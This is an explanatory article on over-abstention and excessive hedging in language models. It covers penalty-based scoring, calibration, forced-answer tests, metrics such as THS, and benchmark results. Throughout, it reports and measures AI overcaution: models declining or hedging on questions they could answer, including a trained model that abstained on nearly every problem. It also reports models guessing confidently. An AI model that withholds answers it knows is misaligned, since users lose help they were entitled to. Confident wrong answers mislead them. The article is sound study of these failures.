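# Over-abstention and excessive hedging in language models

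## What over-abstention and excessive hedging are

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When asked factual questions, they often give wrong answers in a confident tone, an error that researchers call a hallucination. Over-abstention and excessive hedging are the opposite kind of failure. A model over-abstains when it declines a question it could have answered correctly (many papers call this "over-refusal"). It hedges excessively when it expresses more doubt about an answer than its own confidence in that answer warrants, or when it expresses the same doubt about every answer.

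Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, put a quiz question to several models: who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony? The answer is Cleopatra. A model could reply in any of these ways:

- "Cleopatra."
- "Ancient sources can be unreliable and I may be mistaken, but it could possibly have been Cleopatra. Please check this with a historian."
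- "I don't know."
- "Calpurnia."

The answer "Calpurnia" is wrong because she was Caesar's wife, and a reader who trusts the model comes away with a false belief. "I don't know" avoids that harm but leaves out any relevant information the model had. The long reply contains the right name, but a reader who has seen the same disclaimers on every other reply learns nothing from them.

Whether the long reply and "I don't know" are too cautious depends on the model's forced answers, meaning the answers it gives when it may not abstain. If the model is forced to answer the question a hundred times and says Cleopatra ninety-nine times, both replies are far too cautious. If it says Cleopatra fifty times and various other Roman names the rest of the time, some doubt is appropriate. A single cautious reply isn't enough to tell which case it is.

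### Abstaining, hedging and refusing

"Abstention" has a broad sense and a narrow one. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses the broad sense, which covers any refusal to answer a query. It lists five kinds of response that count: stating that the model cannot assist, disputing the question, laying out several perspectives without preferring one, answering cautiously with a disclaimer about some risk, and withholding a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty. A search for the phrase "I don't know" would miss most of these kinds.

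The narrow sense of abstention is more helpful for factual questions. In this sense, a model abstains when it declines because it does not know the answer or is not sure of it. Declining because a request seems harmful is a safety refusal, which a model may give even when it has the answer. The two can look alike in a model's output. Lim and colleagues produced both in response to the Cleopatra question by altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 in two different directions. In one case the model called it a trick question, and in the other it declined because an answer would be "sexually suggestive".

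Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a number from 0 (the system returns the answer) to 1 (it withholds everything). Values in between are partial abstention, which they illustrate with "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..."

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably", "I think" or "I may be mistaken", that lowers the stated confidence of an answer the model still gives. The idea comes from linguistics, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces it to George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership in a category is often a matter of degree and that some words make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Bruce Fraser later described hedging as a way for speakers to adjust how firmly they commit to a claim. On that view, hedging is part of using a language well, and a model that never hedged would inform its users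 poorly.

Whether a hedge is excessive depends on how confident the model is. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the term "faithful uncertainty" for agreement between the confidence a model expresses in words and its internal confidence in that particular answer. By their standard, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. A hedge can fail this test by being too strong or by being the same for every answer. If a model is wrong on a quarter of all questions and opens every reply with "I'm fairly sure, but", the phrase may suit the average reply but doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones.

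### When answering pays

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 points, and a wrong answer −λ points. The number λ is the error penalty: how many correct answers one wrong answer cancels. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score from answering is

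p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ).

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays when this expression is above zero, that is, when p is greater than λ(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. When a wrong answer cancels one correct answer, λ = 1 and the threshold is 1/2. When it cancels three, λ = 3 and the threshold is 3/4.

| Error penalty λ | Confidence threshold | Expected score from answering when 60% sure |
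|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

The row for λ = 0 is ordinary accuracy scoring, where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, which is why most benchmarks reward guessing.

The rule predates language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and proposes stating the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust to it. An earlier version of that paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), points out that people have long taken exams scored this way. India's engineering entrance exam deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and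 many candidates know how confident they must be for a guess to raise their expected score.

Papers put the same scoring rule on different scales, which doesn't change the best decision. Kalai and colleagues mostly give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a partial credit t for abstaining, with t = λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 3, abstaining earns 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is again the threshold. At τ = 0.75 those scores are 0.25, −0.75 and 0, which are the λ = 3 scores of 1, −3 and 0 divided by four.

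The formula does not set the values of λ and p. Whoever builds or judges a system has to choose the penalty λ, and no single value suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note, for example, that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up load limit for an elevator. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cautions that the scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that a model estimates p, its true chance of being right, accurately.

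### Two senses of over-abstention

Once a confidence threshold is set, "the model should have answered" can mean two things. A model over-abstains *in hindsight* when it declines a question it would have answered correctly if forced to answer. It over-abstains *as policy* when it declines even though its confidence was above the threshold. The second judgment depends only on the information the model had at the time, not on whether its answer would have been correct.

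Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and would get 60 of them right. At λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so it declines all 100 and scores 0. Answering them all would have scored 60 − (3 × 40) = −60, so declining was the right decision, even though checking against an answer key would show that 60 of the abstentions withheld correct answers and were over-abstentions in hindsight. At λ = 1, declining all 100 would be a mistake, because answering them would score 60 − 40 = 20.

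A model can also over-abstain without losing a correct answer. A model that is 90% sure at λ = 3 should answer. If it declines, it is over-abstaining as a policy, even on the one question in ten where the forced answer would have been wrong. A count of lost correct answers therefore cannot show that a model is too cautious without a penalty and an estimate of how sure the model was.

Some published scores measure neither sense. The over-abstention rate in the survey by Wen and colleagues is the share of questions marked answerable by human annotators on which the model abstained. Abstaining on a question the model would have got wrong raises this rate as much as abstaining on one it would have got right. A model with little knowledge would therefore look badly over-cautious even if it judged its limits well.

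The policy sense is harder to measure than the hindsight sense because nobody can observe a model's confidence directly. Moon defines a "threshold-compliant" model as one that answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds the stated threshold, and then tests two things that must hold if that probability stays fixed. Raising the threshold should never make the model answer more questions, and the model should never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. A model with stable beliefs that fails either check is not compliant, though passing both does not prove compliance. The abstention rate at a single threshold can also suggest a problem. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%, still abstained on 47% of items. Under the rule, that would be justified only if the model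 gave itself less than a 10% chance of being correct on nearly half of the items.

Decision errors also vary in size. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask models to state their confidence and compute the expected loss from a wrong decision as (1 + λ) times the distance between that confidence and the threshold. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, so declining at 90% confidence loses 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 points per question, while declining at 76% loses only 0.04. Abstaining just above the threshold is therefore an error, but one that hardly matters. The same formula applies when a model answers but should have declined. Wang and colleagues mostly found this second kind of error, as their models almost never abstained, even at penalties as high as 100.

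### Calibration and discrimination

The discussion so far assumes that the model's confidence is a known number. In practice someone has to estimate it, for instance by asking the model to state a percentage or by sampling many answers and counting how often they agree. The resulting score can be good or bad in two independent ways.

Calibration is how closely the score matches the share of answers that are correct. If the score is well calibrated, about 60% of answers with a score of 0.6 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

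Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination with the standard example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every answer. The model has perfect calibration but zero discrimination. Its score is nearly useless for abstention, since any threshold below 0.6 lets every answer through and any threshold above it blocks them all. At λ = 3, the model can only decline everything.

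Suppose the same model has a sharper score over 100 questions. It assigns 0.9 to fifty of them and gets 45 right, and it assigns 0.3 to the other fifty and gets 15 right. The total is still 60 correct, and calibration is still perfect. But at λ = 3 the model can now answer the first fifty and decline the rest, which earns 45 − 3 × 5 = 30 points instead of 0. Over-abstentions in hindsight fall from 60 to 15. The AUROC of this score is about 0.81, so even with fairly good discrimination the model withholds a quarter of its correct answers, a loss that Yona and colleagues call the utility tax.

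Poor calibration causes over-abstention in a different way. Imagine a score that gives 0.5 to every correct answer and 0.4 to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, yet a threshold of 0.75 blocks every answer, because 0.5 is too low a score for answers that are always correct. This fault is comparatively easy to repair. Using questions with known answers, a developer can measure how often answers with each score are correct and rescale the scores to match. Rescaling can't fix the constant score of 0.6, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. So the remedy for a model that declines too much depends on whether its confidence is too low overall or fails to identify the questions it would get right.

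### How training overshot

Over-abstention and excessive hedging grew out of attempts to stop models from guessing. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each invented a different wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know". Developers have tried to train models not to guess, mainly by two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of prompts and desired replies, adjusting its parameters to make those replies more probable. In refusal-aware instruction tuning, developers teach abstention by asking the model many questions, checking its answers against a key, replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know", and training on the result. The training pairs match replies to questions but contain no penalty or threshold, and the training process determines how the model extends the pattern to new questions.

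Fine-tuning a model to abstain often makes it abstain too much. In 2024, Wen and colleagues cited two research groups who had found that such tuning made models more conservative and produced more mistaken abstentions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) treated over-abstention as a defect of the method and traced it to conflicts within the training data. The effect was still large in 2026, when *DeclineCraft* tested models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain, answering with the help of retrieved documents. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, answered 24.5% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for the model it started from.

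On the 401 answerable questions that Trust-Align 7B declined, the original model was right 52.4% of the time. Answering all of them would have scored slightly better than declining at λ = 1 but much worse at λ = 3, so the drop in correct answers alone does not show that the policy is bad. The stronger evidence against it is that the declined questions were hardly harder than average, since the original model's average accuracy was 57.9%. The tuning made the model decline much more often without making it much better at choosing when. *DeclineCraft* ran these models outside the setting their developers had in mind, so the figures show how the training carries over to new conditions, not how the models perform in the intended setting.

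In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can use the 1, 0 and −λ scheme directly as the reward, which builds the threshold into training, but the model can still end up too cautious. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model that solved about 70% of grade-school maths problems was trained with a penalty of roughly 9.4, which puts the threshold near 0.90. After both training runs at that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one that it had solved eight times out of eight before training. Eight successes do not prove that its success rate on a given problem was above 0.90, but the rate must have been above 0.90 on many of them, and on those problems answering would have earned more reward on average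 than abstaining.

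## Testing whether a model declines questions it can answer

To find out whether an "I don't know" withheld a correct answer, a tester has to make the model answer. The forced-answer test does this for a whole set of questions:

1. Take a set of questions with an answer key. Instruct the model to answer every one, ask each question several times in separate conversations, and grade the answers.
2. Mark a question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a cut-off fixed in advance.
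3. Ask all the questions again with abstention allowed, using the instructions the model will have in real use.
4. Sort the questions into four groups: known and answered, known and declined, unknown and answered, unknown and declined.
5. Divide the number of known questions that the model declined by the number of known questions. This is the over-abstention rate. Report it with an interval that reflects the number of questions.

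The instructions in step 3 can distort the result. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, adding an option to abstain the second time. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." That wording suits an experiment on what drives abstention, but it could make an ordinary chatbot look more cautious than it is.

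The interval matters because the rate is calculated only from the known questions. If a model declines 120 of 600 known questions, the rate is 20%, and the standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 17% to 23%. If it declines 10 of 50, the rate is still 20%, but the interval runs from 11% to 33%. For more complicated scores, Moon redrew the test questions at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the result each time. Testers using this method should redraw whole questions rather than single replies, because ten answers to one question carry little information about other questions.

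### Which questions count as known

The version of the test that takes the least compute uses one forced answer per question, as Moon did. It measures over-abstention in hindsight, but a single correct answer may be luck. With several answers per question, the share of correct ones estimates the model's chance of being right, so the test comes closer to judging the policy. The natural cut-off is the confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 4, for example, a question counts as known if the model gets it right at least 80% of the time.

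Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of giving at least eight correct answers out of ten, in which case the question would count as known at a cut-off of 0.8. With twenty samples, the chance of reaching that cut-off falls to 5%. *Causal Evidence* used twenty runs of GPT-4o to estimate how hard each question was.

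Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used a much lower cut-off in *Alignment for Honesty*. They sampled ten answers per question to build training data, and in their main experiments they treated a question as known if even one answer was correct. That cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to an error penalty of only 1/9. A test at λ = 1 that used this cut-off would penalize a model for declining questions it gets right one time in ten, even though it should decline them.

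Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when the model chooses from a short list. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models true/false questions with "Unknown" as a third option. They then took the questions that the models had declined and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, but coin flips would have got 50%. Suppose the model knows a share α of the declined questions and guesses evenly on the rest. The share correct is then

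P = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2P − 1.

With P = 0.66, α is 0.32, so by this estimate the model knew the answer to about a third of the questions it declined. The estimate ranged from 5% to 67% across combinations of model and question set. For questions with four options, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, the same reasoning gives α = (4P − 1)/3.

The correction assumes that a model either answers a question reliably or guesses at random. A model with 66% confidence in its answer to every declined question would also get 66% right, and at λ = 3 it should decline all of them. One rerun per question cannot distinguish these two cases. Repeated forced answers can help, since a model that answers a third of the questions reliably and guesses on the rest should be right every time on the first group and about half the time on the second.

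Abstention also varies between attempts. Ling and colleagues asked the models each declined question three more times, with "Unknown" still available. The models abstained all three times on about two thirds of the questions and answered at least once on the rest, so a tester should repeat step 3 as well as step 1.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers who train a model to abstain usually want to know what the training changed. Yang and colleagues grade the replies from before and after training as correct, wrong or declined, which gives nine combinations. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

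| Before training | Correct after | Wrong after | Declined after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 30 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong | 20 | 140 | 240 | 400 |
| Declined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 470 | 170 | 360 | 1,000 |

The over-conservativeness score is the share of formerly correct questions that the model now declines:

120 / (450 + 30 + 120) = 20%.

The prudence score covers the questions that the earlier version got wrong or declined. It leaves out any that the model now gets right and takes the share declined among the rest:

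240 / (140 + 240) = 63%.

Yang and colleagues then average prudence and one minus over-conservativeness to get an honesty score, which is 72% here. A model that never abstains scores 50%, because its prudence and over-conservativeness are both zero, and so does a model that always abstains, because both are 100%.

Neither score penalises the model for the 30 questions that went from correct to wrong. Yang and colleagues track those losses through ordinary accuracy. The model may also have lost the knowledge to answer some of the 120 questions it declined but used to get right, and forcing it to answer would show how many. If it got 95 of those 120 right, along with 15 of the 240 it declined but used to get wrong, it would have withheld 110 correct answers out of 580 (the 470 it gave plus the 110), or 19%. Declining the other 25 of the 120 would have withheld nothing, because the model could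 no longer answer them.

The two rates are close in this example, but they measure different things. Comparing the model with its earlier version shows what users lost through training, whether because the model became more cautious or because it forgot answers. Forcing the model to answer measures only the caution. It is also the only option for someone who can't access the chatbot's earlier versions.

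Forced answers are an imperfect test because changing the instructions can change a model's answer as well as its willingness to give it. Moon compared the models' abstentions with those of a simple rule that declined the same number of questions but picked the ones with the lowest estimated chance of being answered correctly. On average, the models withheld 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the rule did. Two other ways of handling answers that changed between prompts gave figures of 1.3 and 14.8. A small difference between two abstention policies may therefore come from the prompts.

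### A set of questions the model should know

Yang and colleagues also built PKQA ("prior known question answering"), a test set of questions whose answers the model very probably knows. They had the model write simple questions with short answers on 22 topics, from films to finance. They removed near-duplicates, used ChatGPT to check the answers, and dropped every question that the model then failed to answer correctly. This left 1,000 questions with a baseline accuracy of 100%, so any abstention on them counts as over-abstention. A companion set, PUQA, tests prudence by asking who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, none of which the model should be able to answer.

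PKQA detects severe over-caution but can miss milder forms, because the questions a model writes for itself tend to be easy. One of the fine-tuned models declined 9.4% of PKQA questions, but on a set of factual questions from another source it declined 24.4% of those it had previously answered correctly. PKQA also suits only the model that wrote it, so testing a different model requires a new set.

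Without training the model, Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt permitting it to say it could not answer. The model declined 15 of these 1,000 easy questions, and at least 17 other replies no longer contained the correct answer. Counting those replies as abstentions too would have more than doubled the over-abstention rate.

### Whether the model declines the right questions

A model can keep its over-abstention rate low by rarely abstaining. Abstention precision instead measures the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. In the example, the earlier version got 240 of the 360 declined questions wrong, so abstention precision is 67%. By comparison, a model that declined at random would score about the error rate over all questions, which is 40% here. The fine-tuned model Trust-Align 7B had an abstention precision of 47.6%, against about 42.1% for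 declining at random.

Declining a group of questions improves the score when the share the model would have got right is below the confidence threshold. In the example that share is one third, so the 360 abstentions as a group improve the score at any λ above 0.5. But such a group can still contain many questions worth answering. With a stated threshold of 0.5 and an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, which is below the threshold, so declining them looks sensible. Yet across the twelve model versions Moon tested, which on average abstained almost as often, a recalibrated confidence score could select 46% of the questions, and forced answers to that subset were right 71% of the time.

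Benchmarks sometimes use "precision" in a different sense. *AbstentionBench* (2025) labels each question by whether abstaining is appropriate, and reports that models generally have high abstention precision, meaning that most of their abstentions are on questions where abstaining is labeled appropriate. This metric does not measure how many answers the models knew but withheld, and it depends on how many of the benchmark's questions call for abstention.

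The abstention rate on answerable questions, which Wen and colleagues use, has a similar gap because it doesn't measure whether the model would have answered the declined questions correctly. Li and Gu (2026) report in *AbstentionOPSD* that their training raised this rate from 0 to 3.2% in a 4-billion-parameter model, or about 11 of 340 questions. The model's correct answers on the same questions fell from 308 to 296, which suggests that it would have answered many of the 11 correctly, but confirming this would require forcing it to answer them.

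### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

A developer choosing between two models often wants one number that weighs lost answers against avoided errors. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* proposes the Truthful Helpfulness Score, or THS. It places each model on a graph, with the share of correct answers P_c on the horizontal axis and the share of wrong answers P_w on the vertical axis. Let the baseline model be at (c, w), the model under test at (P_c, P_w), and a perfect model at (1, 0). THS is a ratio of two cross products, where the cross product of (a, b) and (d, e) is ae − bd:

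THS = (P_c × w − P_w × c) / (1 × w − 0 × c) = P_c − P_w × (c / w).

This is the average score per question under the familiar scoring rule, with λ = c/w. The baseline's ratio of correct to wrong answers silently sets the error penalty. In the example, the baseline got 600 right and 400 wrong, so λ = 1.5 and

THS = 0.470 − 0.170 × 1.5 = 0.215.

The baseline always scores 0. The implied confidence threshold, λ/(1 + λ), equals c/(c + w), which is the baseline's accuracy on the questions it attempts. The penalty for an error therefore rises with the baseline's accuracy. In the paper's experiments, Llama 3 8B got 80.6% of one set of multiple-choice science questions right and 19.5% wrong, which implies a penalty of about 4.1. Llama 2 7B got 29.3% right and 70.7% wrong on a set of open-ended questions, which implies a penalty of about 0.41. The penalty for a wrong answer is thus ten times as large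 in the first test as in the second, for reasons unrelated to the harm the answer does.

THS is fair for comparing several ways of training the same model on the same questions, but misleading for comparing different models or question sets. A developer who already has a penalty in mind should use that penalty instead. At λ = 3, the example model scores 0.470 − 0.510 = −0.04, which is far better than the baseline's −0.60 but slightly worse than abstaining on everything.

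To argue for the new score, *Utilize the Flow* constructs four models, M1 to M4, from a baseline that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Honesty score | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.800 | 0.10 |
| M2 | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0.794 | 0.15 |
| M3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| M4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Each model is better than the one above it at any positive penalty for wrong answers, because it gives at least as many correct answers and no more wrong ones, and improves on at least one of the two. The honesty score nevertheless puts M1 above M2 and ties M3 with M4. M2 declines 15 questions the baseline answered correctly, while M1 declines 10, which lowers M2's honesty score relative to M1's. But M2 also correctly answers five questions the baseline got wrong, and the prudence score leaves those five out. M3 and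 M4 tie for a similar reason. M3 declines every question the baseline got wrong and M4 answers them all correctly, yet both get a perfect honesty score. The honesty score correctly places M2 below M1 on how much old knowledge the training hid, but it fails as an overall ranking of the models.

The paper reports that several other metrics also misrank the models, but some of these misrankings result from how it calculated the metrics. For example, it gives reliable accuracy, the share of attempted answers that are correct, as 0.80 for M1 and 0.778 for M2. Counting every answer to a question that was previously answered correctly as correct, including ten per model that are now wrong, gives the same figures. Grading the actual answers gives 30/50 = 0.60 for M1 and 30/45 = 0.67 for M2, which is the right order. Reliable accuracy still cannot separate M3 from M4, since neither gives any wrong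 answers.

### Grading errors

All of these scores depend on sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined, and a sorting mistake can look like over-abstention. The crudest method is to search for set phrases. Yang and colleagues looked for "I apologize", "not familiar with" and "however, I must point out", among others. The grading program in *Utilize the Flow* searches for refusal phrases and checks the answer only if it finds none. Such rules could count "Canberra. However, I must point out that many people say Sydney" as an abstention, even though it correctly names Australia's capital.

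Phrase matching also misses abstentions. Moon compared a language-model grader with a rule that checked the first sentence of each reply for an abstention phrase. The language model classified about 20% of replies as abstentions, and more than a third of those had no such phrase there. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with careful blind labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a rule-based grader that used the first-sentence test and matched answers against a list.

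Some replies both abstain and answer. One question in Yang and colleagues' data is whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark. The answer key has "True", which is doubtful, as Yang and colleagues point out. After training, the model apologised that it could not provide an answer, then added that the claim was inaccurate and that no record supported it. A search for abstention phrases counts this reply as declining, though a reader would take it as a "no". For their accuracy figure, Yang and colleagues count any reply containing the correct answer as "loosely correct", even if it also contains an abstention phrase. Such a reply can therefore raise both accuracy and over-conservativeness.

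A language model used as a judge could count a hedged reply, such as "Probably Cleopatra, but I'm not certain", as either an answer or an abstention, depending on its instructions. The judge prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) rules out abstention when a model answers "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty", which implies that a correct answer with enough caveats may count as an abstention. Under the instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), however, a reply that answers one reasonable reading of the question with a disclaimer is not an abstention.

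The choice can move every headline number. Suppose that 45 of the 450 answers in the example that stayed correct carry heavy caveats, and the judge counts them as abstentions:

| Score | Hedged answers counted as answers | Hedged answers counted as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Over-conservativeness | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| Prudence | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Honesty score | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| Abstention precision | 66.7% | 59.3% |
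| THS | 0.215 | 0.170 |

The model would look much more likely to withhold answers, even though it gave all 45. If the model has a fault, that fault is excessive hedging, which needs a different test.

Lim and colleagues have the judge fill in separate yes/no fields for whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer, so the judge doesn't have to choose between the two. When they altered the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to induce abstention, 28% of its replies withheld an answer entirely, while another 60% expressed abstention but attempted an answer anyway. With only the abstention field, both kinds of reply would have counted simply as abstentions.

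Even a good judge needs checking by hand. Lim and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 200 replies. It sometimes marked direct answers as abstentions and sometimes missed real abstentions. These errors nearly cancelled out in the overall rate (44% for the judge, 46% for humans), but they may not cancel out within a single group, such as known questions that the model declined. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks with tools, the judge disagreed with the human majority on only 4 of 200 replies, but it had wrongly marked all four as abstentions. A tester should therefore read a sample of the replies counted as over-abstentions, since wrongly marking answers as abstentions inflates the over-abstention rate.

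## How often current models decline, and how often they guess

Most published tests of factual knowledge sort a model's replies into correct, wrong and declined. The shares in each category show that the leading models of late 2026 behave very differently on questions they can't answer. They can't show whether a cautious model is too cautious unless the model is also made to answer the questions it declined.

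### Correct, wrong and declined answers on AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models must answer from memory. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention earns nothing, which is the scoring rule from earlier with λ = 1. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

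The test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A model that answers every question and gets 95% right has a rate of 100%, and a model that never answers has a rate of 0%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the rate as a share of all answers. That can't be right, because the article's own example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%.

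Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest plain accuracy, 68%.

The definitions imply that Fable 5.1 answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or got partly right the other 10%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, so its accuracy a satisfies a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, which makes a about 59%.

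| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (first version of the test) | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |

Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher only when λ is below about 0.5. At λ = 3, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 scores about 2, barely more than a model that never answers.

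Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so that score is at most 46. With so few wrong answers, this means its accuracy is at most about 48%. Argon therefore left at least roughly half of the questions without a full answer.

A developer's reputation for caution is a poor guide to its next model. A year earlier, Google and Anthropic had the opposite habits. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic led because its models gave few wrong answers, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mainly to higher accuracy. Anthropic's models have since begun to answer more often. According to *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy but only 15th on avoiding hallucinations. Google went from a model that answered almost everything to one that declines about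 a third of the time.

Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained models on them, but there is no sign of this in the scores. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that much of the guessing results from how benchmarks are graded. Suppose two models know the same 60 answers out of 100. The first declines the other 40 questions, while the second guesses at all 40 and gets 4 right. Graded on accuracy, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. If each wrong answer also subtracts one point (a penalty of λ = 1), the second model scores 28 and the first still scores 60.

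Accuracy scoring sets λ at 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who use accuracy to choose between versions of a model will therefore tend to keep the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can change this while the main benchmarks still give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the questions themselves.

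The choice of score changes which model leads the latest AA-Omniscience results. Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy, and Carbon ranks first on the net score. Google turned towards caution after Artificial Analysis began publishing net scores. This timing is consistent with the scores influencing Google, though it may have had other reasons.

The argument does not fully explain how particular models behave. All developers have faced the incentive it describes, yet in one comparison of 25 models, discussed below, the share of questions declined ranged from 0.3% to 56%.

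### What developers publish about their own models

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes its tested abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results on the public AA-Omniscience questions. The two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on the scale used above), slightly below that of the earlier Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error.

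Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was almost the same, so it must have added about one wrong answer for each correct answer it gained. The two models are about equally good on this test at λ = 1, but Mythos 5.1 is worse at λ = 3.

Anthropic's figure of 57 is not comparable with the 46 that Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1, because Anthropic published its figure in September, before Artificial Analysis dropped the easiest questions. The Fable 5.1 entry also covers a setup in which another Claude model can take over when the safeguards block a request.

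Two versions of GPT-5 from 2025 often guessed on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that the August version got 46% right and 49% wrong, and the October version got 44% right and 52% wrong. If those are shares of all questions, the August version declined only about 5% and the October version about 4%. If a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned (λ = 1), both versions would have scored higher by declining every question.

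More recent OpenAI tests are closer to everyday use. For the *GPT-5.2* card, a grading model with web access looked for factual errors in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations that users had flagged for containing errors. OpenAI measured how often Astra's reply contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

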